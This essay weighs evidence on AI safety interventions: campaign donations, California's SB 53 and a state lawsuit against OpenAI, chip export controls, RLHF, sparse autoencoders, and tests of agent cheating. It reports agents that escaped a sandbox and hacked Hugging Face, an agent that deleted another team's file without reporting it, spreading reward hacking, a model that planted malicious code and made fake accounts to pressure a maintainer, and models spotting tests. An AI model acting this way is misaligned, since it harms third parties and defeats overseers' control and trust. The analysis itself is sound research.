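Neyman expected technology companies to spend millions against Bores, and in one part of the calculation assumed about $2 million. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that by the week before the primary, the super PAC Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, had spent $7.6 million against him. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting him, which Neyman's calculation did not allow for. If the two sides' dollars were equally effective, the total of about $18 million moved the race only as much as $2.4 million spent for Bores would have done unopposed.

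The opposing money seems to have come first, so we can't conclude that each donation to Bores provoked an equal response. The larger danger is that money on this scale deters other legislators. Bores warned that it would, and Neyman recognised that Bores's defeat would make the super PAC look more frightening. A victory might make it look less so, and much of a donation's value may therefore depend on what politicians elsewhere learn from the result.

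Neyman's estimate became more favorable during the race. In the discussion of *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, from April 2026, Neyman estimated that a $3,500 donation would raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.04 percentage points, which is less than $90,000 per point. Neyman's October 2025 method would have given about $210,000 per point for donations made late in the race. One reason for the change was that Neyman now thought a very close result more likely.

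The result of the primary on 23 June could not show whether Neyman was right about the value of donations. Suppose early donations raised Bores's chance of winning from 20 to 30 per cent if Neyman's model is right, and left it at 20 per cent if donations do nothing. Someone who thought the two views equally likely beforehand should believe Neyman's with 60 per cent confidence after a victory and 47 per cent after a defeat. Telling a 20 per cent success rate from a 30 per cent one would take well over a hundred similar races.

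The margin is more informative than who won. If Bores lost by a few hundred votes, another $300,000 of advertising might have changed the outcome. If he lost by 20,000, no plausible donation would have, but the gift could still have been a good bet at the time. Neither a win nor a loss would test the figure of 200 microdooms, because even a winner would need years in Congress before anyone could judge his influence. Two days later, Neyman made a similar case for Wiener's congressional campaign in *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, but that adds only one more race as evidence.

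### What companies have done under the laws

SB 53 was meant to change companies' behaviour only modestly. A California State Senate press release from Wiener's office says that the bill "codifies" voluntary commitments that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. The law could still do more at companies that had promised less, or prevent the others from backsliding. But less than two months after it took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The law did not prevent this because it leaves companies largely free to decide what their frameworks contain.

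Enforcement is also weak. ARI points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If a company had a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected fine for a violation would be at most $100,000. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it, applied to companies whose training runs cost more than $100 million, a thousand times that expected fine. Bad publicity may well worry companies more than the fine does.

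The first prominent accusation came from outside the government, from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's complaint that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments for its new Astra models, including for loss of control, after committing to do so. No court has ruled on the accusation, but it shows how a law can strengthen a voluntary promise, since breaking the promise may now be illegal.

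The first major test of SB 53's reporting rule came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A state official told legislators at a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Even reportable incidents are reported to the state, not to the public. At the same hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

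The attack changed OpenAI's position more than the campaigns had. The company had opposed both of Wiener's bills, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its support could make a stronger law much easier to pass, which is another reason to have drafts ready before an accident.

The strictest duties for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act start at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold of 10²⁶. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls tenfold in about two years. If a model only just reaches California's threshold today, developers could train an equally capable one below that threshold almost immediately, but not below the EU's for about two years.

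Companies can show that they meet the EU's requirements by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The clearest sign of an effect so far is OpenAI's compliance document of May 2026, which shows that the rules influence what a company discloses. It is harder to tell whether the rules have changed how OpenAI tests or protects its models, because the company already had a framework.

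### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a section of its civil code that lets officials act against public nuisances, both much older than SB 53.

Bonta mainly argues that OpenAI misled people. OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. But according to the complaint, it failed to follow its own policies, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

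If the suit succeeds, it will show that existing law already provides some of the accountability that campaigners want from new laws, so those laws would add less. Voluntary promises would also carry more force, since a company could be held liable for breaking them. Companies might respond by taking more care, or by promising less.

But the suit also shows that older laws can't easily make a company hand over information. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), Bonta accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing the state's investigations. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. A broader duty to report incidents would have given the state some of the information it sought without a dispute.

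### How opponents' predictions compare with events

SB 1047's opponents predicted that the dangers were remote. Less than two years after Newsom vetoed the bill, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to. The attack killed nobody, so it doesn't confirm the fear of mass death, but loss of control can no longer be called hypothetical. Newsom had also objected that the bill covered only the largest models and so might give the public "a false sense of security". The models in this attack were among OpenAI's most advanced, the kind the bill would have focused on.

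Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Even if he is right, the bill might not have prevented it. An auditor might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, or might have visited months earlier and seen nothing wrong. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed the bill, told Mission Local they didn't regret opposing it, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation.

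Critics also predicted economic harm, warning that SB 1047 would drive developers out of California and discourage companies from sharing their models. Nearly a year after SB 53 took effect, Bonta's complaint still describes the state as home to many of the leading AI companies, and AI has improved faster in 2026 than before. This counts against the idea that any state safety law would seriously damage the industry. It is much weaker evidence about SB 1047, whose audits and liability would have cost companies more. SB 53 requires little beyond what companies already do, which limits both its cost and its effect.

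### Does compliance lower the risk?

No direct evidence links compliance with these laws to a lower risk of catastrophe. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. A fall in serious incidents would be a useful proxy, but there is no comparable count from before the law to set against the 80 cases that OpenAI reportedly admitted, and many incidents don't have to be reported. The third factor is therefore a judgement, as is Neyman's 5 per cent.

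Supporters of SB 53 also point to its indirect effect. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy. Governments that act before they have such evidence may choose bad rules, but they may act too late if they wait for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that SB 53 directly removes 0.02 percentage points of risk, and that the evidence it produces raises the chance of a much stronger law by 5 points. If the stronger law would remove 2 points of risk, the evidence removes an expected 0.1 points, five times the direct effect. This makes the gaps in reporting more serious, because a law that collects little evidence loses most of its value. Singer and colleagues want the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and to become better able to evaluate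 models.

The same applies to laws that would make companies submit their models for testing. A mandatory test protects the public only as far as the testing agency has the staff to find a danger and the power to block the model. If the agency can properly examine half of new models, finds 60 per cent of the dangerous flaws in those it examines, and manages to stop a release in 30 per cent of the cases where it finds one, it prevents only

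0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09,

or 9 per cent of dangerous releases. Doubling its staff so that it could examine every model would raise this to 18 per cent. Giving it firm legal power to block every model that fails would raise it from 9 to 30 per cent without any new staff.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how little outsiders can do without such powers. OpenAI voluntarily let independent researchers in but restricted them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. An agency with legal powers could have set its own terms, if it employed people who knew what to look for. Where a testing law already exists, a donor may therefore do more good by campaigning for the agency's budget and powers than for another law.

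## Have controls on AI chips had the effect claimed for them?

Many strategists expected controls on AI chips to have an unusually large effect for the effort involved, because very few firms can make the chips. A single rule for those firms affects every developer who needs their chips, even in countries where the government that wrote the rule has no authority. A testing agency, by contrast, has to examine every company's models. Chips are also harder to hide than copies of a model, because inspectors can count them and the largest collections use as much electricity as a medium-sized city.

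The main test began on 7 October 2022, when the US government restricted exports to China of AI chips and the technology for making them. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, identified four points in the supply chain where US firms dominated: AI chip designs, the software for designing chips, the machines for making them, and those machines' components. Nvidia accounted for 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China. Because every advanced chip factory relied on US equipment, the government could also forbid foreign factories to make advanced AI chips for Chinese designers. Earlier, narrower rules had failed. In 2015 officials barred Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies.

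Supporters of chip controls have two aims, which call for different measures of success. Some want to keep the United States far enough ahead of China that it can slow down without losing the lead. The 2022 rules were meant to protect that lead, so they should be judged by how much longer the lead in AI models is than it would have been without controls. Others want to make a limit on AI development verifiable, and the measure for that is the share of the world's chips that inspectors could find and monitor.

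### Forecasts from 2022

Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, gave the clearest dated forecasts. In the first one to three years, the controls would have a "truly devastating" effect on China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them. In years four to ten, the effects would still be deep, but China would probably find other suppliers, partly because foreign firms would remove US components from their products. Sheehan thought the outcome after that was deeply uncertain, and that China's chip industry might emerge strong and free of US control.

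CSIS was more specific about SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors. It described the controls as an attempt to put SMIC's 14-nanometre production line out of business, and thought that the company's advanced factories might have to slow or stop. (Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips.)

In the Effective Altruism Forum post *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, poppinfresh (2022) was unsure whether the restrictions would set Chinese AI back by years or decades. A commenter guessed "a few years".

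The forecast about SMIC was wrong. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projects that SMIC's advanced capacity will keep rising through 2027, and Chinese factories now make chips in the 5-to-7-nanometre class. But Sheehan was right that China would be short of advanced chips, and the shortage has outlasted the three years. In September 2026 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it couldn't meet demand at home, according to Shilov's (2026) *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

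The commenter's guess of a few years' delay looks much too high so far. In May 2026 Anthropic put the US lead over China in models at several months or more, and the AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months. If the controls had slowed China by three years, then without them Chinese AI would now be more than two years ahead of American AI, which hardly anyone believes.

### The gap in chips

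Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. The gap may widen. Epoch AI, where both work, projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which together imply a gap of about 99 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China supplied, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

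In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) compared individual sites. They counted the cooling units on each building of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, using satellite images. They then worked out how much heat the units could remove, and so how much power the computers could use. Blurred fan blades and water vapour showed which buildings were running. They estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales.

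Horinger's estimated computing capacity equals that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, with a range of roughly 3 to 12 per cent. Only two of the Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that by early 2028 the site will have about an eighth of the capacity that Colossus 2 has now.

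These comparisons show that China's own chips are no substitute for Nvidia's, but they don't measure the effect of the controls, because SMIC was already about eight years behind Intel in 2022. Without controls, Chinese companies would have bought more American chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would have more than four times the combined power of all the Ascend 910C chips (Huawei's main AI processor) sold by March 2026.

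DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, shows how the shortage affects a company. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models, and that the company still relied mostly on Western hardware to answer users. By May 2026, US officials and news outlets were saying that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on American chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China.

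Other companies may be managing with Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 of them, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half* takes this as a sign that China is outgrowing the controls. Meituan's claim does suggest that the controls can no longer prevent large training runs altogether. But if its chips are as fast as the 910C, all 50,000 together have about 3 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, which makes training on them more expensive.

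### Smuggling, renting and changes of policy

*The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar, 2026) reports that about $10 billion worth of restricted chips have reached China. This is more than the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates Horinger cost to build and equip. In one case, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Nvidia's chief executive told Congress that his company had broken no trade laws.

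Chinese companies could also rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models in South-East Asian data centres full of American chips. This was legal because export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close the loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

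US policy has itself changed direction several times:

- In October 2023 the government tightened the 2022 rules.
- In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Four months later the new administration said it would not enforce it.
- In December 2025 President Trump let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese buyers, with the government taking 25 per cent of the revenue.
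- In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted renting.

The November rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that the seller knows will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the government saw a risk of smuggling.

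At least one forecast suggested that the policy might not last. Metaculus' *Will chips covered by the 2022 US export controls be exported* (2023) put the chance that companies would export such chips to China at 5 per cent before 2024, 40 per cent before 2026 and 60 per cent before 2032. It is unclear who gave these figures or when. Trump's decision came in December 2025, so 40 per cent was reasonable whether or not the first shipments left before 2026.

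The executive branch made all four changes without a new law. A few officials can write or undo a rule that affects every developer in China. A donor who helps win a chip control therefore can't count on it lasting, and should discount its value more than a statute's.

### How a large gap in compute can go with a small gap in models

The 25-fold gap between Huawei and Nvidia overstates China's disadvantage, because Chinese companies also use American chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the total computing power installed in the United States with the total Chinese firms can use, including what they rent. On this measure, the gap would be about sixfold in 2027 without stricter enforcement.

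Even a sixfold gap translates into a short delay, because the amount of computing behind the best models grows so quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the computing used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms, improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, have the same effect as tripling the number of chips each year. Together these multiply the leaders' effective computing power by 3 × 4.1 = 12.3 each year. If a country has equally good algorithms but r times less computing power, it lags by

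ln(r) / ln(12.3) years.

Each doubling of the gap adds only 3.3 months to the lag, so a sixfold gap gives about nine months and a 25-fold gap gives 15. The formula is rough, since it assumes that both countries' computing grows at the same rate and that each puts the same share into its best model. A Chinese company could reduce its lag by putting more of its chips into one training run, but it would then have fewer to serve customers.

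Chinese developers also learn from American models. They open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect a model's answers and train their own models on them, a practice US companies call distillation attacks. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, reports that US firms also build training data and sell it to Chinese developers. Chip controls don't directly stop either practice, though developers still need some computing power to use this material.

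### Could tighter controls secure a lead of one to two years?

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To do so, it would have to stop smuggling, offshore renting and distillation, and tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

Rhodium Group's estimates allow a partial check of Anthropic's range. The group estimates that strict enforcement, including an end to H200 sales, would double the 2027 gap in computing power from sixfold to twelvefold. By the formula above, that would raise the lag from about nine months to 12, the bottom of the range. A lag of 24 months would require a gap of about 150 times, far more than anyone projects.

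The rest of the lead would have to come from preventing distillation and from AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic argues that companies with more computing power can run more experiments and find better algorithms, so their advantage compounds. If so, the assumption of equal algorithms fails and the lag could be much longer. This is plausible, but the gap in computing power has been large for some time and Chinese models are still only months behind. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling them chips.

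Anthropic gave no probability, but anyone can compare its range with the actual gap between US and Chinese models in 2028. The November rule on renting partly meets one of Anthropic's conditions.

### Do controls speed up China's chip industry?

Sheehan and other analysts had warned of this before 2022. Chip designers, factories and toolmakers improve by working together. Chinese designers could use factories in Taiwan, and Chinese factories could buy foreign machines, so they had little reason to work with weaker Chinese partners until the controls gave them one. Satellites are a discouraging precedent. The US share of satellite exports fell from 73 per cent to 25 per cent in the decade after the government restricted them.

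Anthropic replies that China began spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls, and that there is little evidence that it is catching up. It quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imported chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. CSIS replied in 2022 that controls on chips alone might well backfire, and that this was why the US government had also restricted design software, machines and components.

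Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 show how much depends on who is right. In its looser scenario, Chinese companies rent American chips through US cloud providers under supervision. The last column applies the formula above.

| US policy | China's chip production | Gap in computing power, 2030 | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | grows slowly | 5 times | 8 months |
| Looser | grows quickly | 3 times | 5 months |
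| Strict | grows slowly | 17 times | 14 months |
| Strict | grows quickly | 5 times | 8 months |

If China's production grows at the same rate whatever the United States does, strict controls lengthen the lag by about six months when growth is slow and about two and a half months when it is fast. But if strict controls cause the fast growth, the right comparison is between the first row and the last, and the controls have not lengthened the lag by 2030.

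The controls would still help earlier. In 2027 the gap is 12 times under strict enforcement and seven times under the looser policy, a difference of about two and a half months. This objection therefore matters much less to someone who expects dangerous AI within two years than to someone who expects it in the 2030s. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting US leadership.

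### Could inspectors find the chips?

The AI Futures Project estimates that under Plan A, its proposed deal between the United States and China, the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the method, most chips are in data centres that are hard to hide because they are so large and use so much electricity. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures Nvidia's chips. Auditors in the chip factories would track new chips.

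Nobody has tried this, and recent experience suggests that the last few per cent would be difficult. Customer records are least reliable for smuggled chips, because smugglers lie about the customer. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, $10 billion buys about 320,000 chips. Adding all the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026 brings the total to about a million H100-equivalents, so an allowance of 1.5 per cent is 15,000. If investigators missed one smuggled chip in 20, or about 16,000, they would exceed that allowance.

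Hiding 15,000 H100-equivalents would not take much space. The first AI building at Horinger holds about 19,000 of them and uses 42 megawatts. Another part of the campus has no powerful AI chips, but its buildings look nearly identical from above except for their cooling equipment, which a government could disguise. The high end of Cottier and Bye's estimate for the whole site is four times the low end. Inspectors with access to the buildings and company records would do much better than analysts with satellite photographs.

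Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server would send a chip a coded question that only that chip could answer, and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less would prove that the chip was within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This could show that a chip sold to Singapore had gone to Beijing. The method would not detect what the chip was computing, and it would fail if someone extracted the chip's secret key.

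Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who has recommended grants to groups developing technology to monitor data centres, thinks the technology would take one to two years to get ready. Existing rules rely mostly on paperwork, and the November rule applies only if a seller knows how a data centre will use the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses American chips unless sellers have to identify their customers. A donor who cares mainly about verification may do better to fund monitoring technology and better records than another campaign to tighten export limits, because the technology and records would be useful whether or not the United States keeps its lead.

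### Do controls make an agreement harder?

Within days of the 2022 rules, one commenter on poppinfresh's post pointed out that if China no longer depended on American chips, the United States couldn't use them to press for safety standards. Another thought China would see the controls as a sign that it was in an arms race, which would encourage it to invest more in AI.

Anthropic replies that talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. Controls have at least not stopped the two governments from talking. The United States issued the November rule days before Trump left to meet President Xi in Shenzhen. Chips have also helped in bargaining, though not over safety. According to SemiAnalysis, the US commerce secretary said that Nvidia had to resume sales to China before China would resume shipping important industrial materials.

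The two aims of chip controls can also conflict. Limits on sales give Chinese companies a reason to smuggle chips or buy Chinese ones, and inspectors can't trace either kind through Nvidia's records. A policy that extended the US lead by a few months could therefore leave inspectors with more chips to find and make them more dependent on China's help in finding them.

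## Has technical safety research had the effect claimed for it?

Technical safety research, unlike chip controls, needs no government to enforce it. Its supporters expect researchers to find a way of making AI safer, developers to adopt it, and the method to keep working as models become more capable. We can check each step separately. If they are right, a new method should beat simpler ones at some practical task, developers should use it sooner than they would have without the research, and misbehaviour should stay rare as capabilities grow. Attendees at the February 2026 summit ranked technical research only tenth among fields needing more resources, but nobody asked them how well past research had worked.

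### Training from human feedback

The clearest case of adoption is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model learns to give answers that the second rates highly. The safety researcher Paul Christiano worked on the method from 2017 to 2020, mostly at OpenAI. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge its actions. He expected simple versions to fail once people could no longer tell good actions from bad ones, and saw RLHF as a first step towards methods that would still work then.

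Most machine learning researchers initially thought reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was impractical because human judgements are expensive. By the end of 2022, OpenAI had used it to build ChatGPT, and it became central to commercial chatbots. Its adoption was a clear success, but developers chose it because it made their products more useful, so it may also have brought dangerous AI closer.

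Christiano (2023) argues in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that this research did more good than harm. Researchers need basic alignment methods to work before they can test solutions to the harder problems, and several more ambitious methods use the same components as RLHF. Other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway because it was useful. Holding it back would also have created an overhang, in which people underestimated AI for longer and then increased investment more suddenly. Christiano's "wild guess" is that his own work brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

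A commenter on the post thought the harm was much greater, arguing that RLHF deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft equivalent to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. The disagreement was smaller than it first seemed. The commenter estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra money came to 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The commenter thought the extra money would speed up AI three to five times as much per dollar as average AI investment, which would raise Christiano's one or two weeks to between three and ten.

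Losing even a few weeks could outweigh a lot of research. At the illustrative rate used earlier for pacing, about 0.1 percentage points of risk a day, a loss of one to four weeks adds 7,000 to 27,000 microdooms, which is as much as 400 to 1,700 careers would avert at 16 microdooms each. But that rate was for the period just before superintelligence, and Christiano thinks a week lost in 2018 mattered much less because few people were then doing anything to reduce the risk. His argument is reasonable, but it also reduces the benefit he claims, since having RLHF early helped only the few people who were ready to build on it.

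### What evidence would settle the dispute?

The two sides disagree most about how much RLHF improved the product. A rough test is to compare two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which learned by imitating answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003, which went through full RLHF. Christiano says that side-by-side comparisons showed a modest improvement, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a free chatbot that anyone could use. But text-davinci-003 may also have had newer training data. And because text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings, the comparison tests only the last stage of RLHF.

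The commenter pointed instead to Sydney, the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, RLHF may have determined whether a chatbot could be sold. But nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and the company might have made other mistakes.

Any large developer could run a cleaner test by training copies of one base model with and without RLHF, spending the same amount on human labour for each, and having users choose between them blind. If users chose the RLHF model only slightly more often, that would support Christiano, because then RLHF can't have been responsible for much of the investment that followed ChatGPT.

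Evidence about how soon others would have developed RLHF would help show how large an effect safety researchers had by developing it early, but not whether that effect was good or bad. One commenter argued that the work had no net effect if other people would have done it anyway. Christiano replied that doing something sooner still matters. A longer lead increases both the harm and the benefit, so to tell which was greater, we would also need to know how heavily later safety work depended on RLHF. The early start was probably worth several days if the methods developers now use to align their models could not have been built without RLHF, but it is harder to defend if those methods came from elsewhere.

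### A research agenda that its own researchers marked down

Sparse autoencoders are an example of the first step, when researchers are still finding out whether a method works. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, which people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller program trained to rewrite each list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each item would match a concept, such as "deception", so that they could see which concepts a model was using. Much of interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside models, adopted the method.

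In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who had worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, tested whether this effort had produced a useful tool. They reasoned that a method capable of eventually serving ambitious purposes should already do something simpler methods couldn't. They used sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, and compared the results with those of a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers and checks it against a threshold. They trained both methods on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different collections and used jailbreaks absent from the training data.

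The linear probe was almost perfect, including on unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single item from the autoencoder's dictionary couldn't fit even its training examples. One that used about 20 items did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones. Extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when given only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activations, so the autoencoder was evidently losing relevant information.

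Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and suggested that the field had somewhat overinvested in them, but they did not call the method useless or rule out returning to it. It had helped them notice that harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets, though they thought they could have found this without it.

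One task is not much evidence, as they acknowledge, but other results support the same conclusion. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even on the tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects, so the results are not fully independent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a separate group (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were already known. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features.

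Researchers rarely lower an estimate of their own agenda in public, and this revision was probably worth more than many positive results. As an invented example, suppose 50 people would have spent two more years on a method worth a third as much as the alternatives, and half of them switched to the alternatives after reading a negative result. The switch gains 25 × 2 × ⅔, or the equivalent of about 33 person-years of work on the alternatives. If five people spent a year on the test, the gain was more than six times the work they put in. A count of research years would leave out this gain unless somebody also lowered the weight given to the abandoned topic.

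The project also found that linear probes worked, and Smith and colleagues expect that they could already provide cheap monitoring of the most advanced models. A donor who had funded the project because of sparse autoencoders would have been wrong about the method but might still have paid for something useful.

### Do newer models misbehave less?

If safety methods are working, misbehaviour should become rarer, or at least not more common, as models improve. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The rates below, from Faisal (2026) and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, are averages over 25 such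 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

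The most useful comparison is between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, because they come from one developer and one line of models. The rate fell by ten points, or about 70 per cent. The margins of error are wide, but even the top of the range for Opus 5.5 (1.2 to 7.8 per cent) is well below the rate for Opus 5. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't have trained on them. It sells private tests to AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself.

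Earlier tests showed no such improvement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave models hacking exercises with rules about what they could attack. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, each from 475 runs. Chance could move each figure by about three points, so the three models are effectively tied. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear link between cheating and capability. AISI infers that how developers train a model, including alignment training, makes a substantial difference. The nearly eightyfold spread in Gray Swan's results supports this, since the models do not differ eightyfold in capability.

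The risk from cheating depends on how much damage each cheat does as well as how often agents cheat. If Opus 5.5 cheats 3.4 times less often than Opus 5 but its average cheat does more than 3.4 times as much damage, the total damage goes up. Tests of single agents also don't show how agents behave in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. If each of 256 agents independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheated would be 87 per cent, and the others could then copy it.

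### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests?

AISI also had a real incident to study. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. The model tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs.

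When AISI (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports a similar result from Anthropic's simulations, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 per cent. But the newer models in AISI's replay said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

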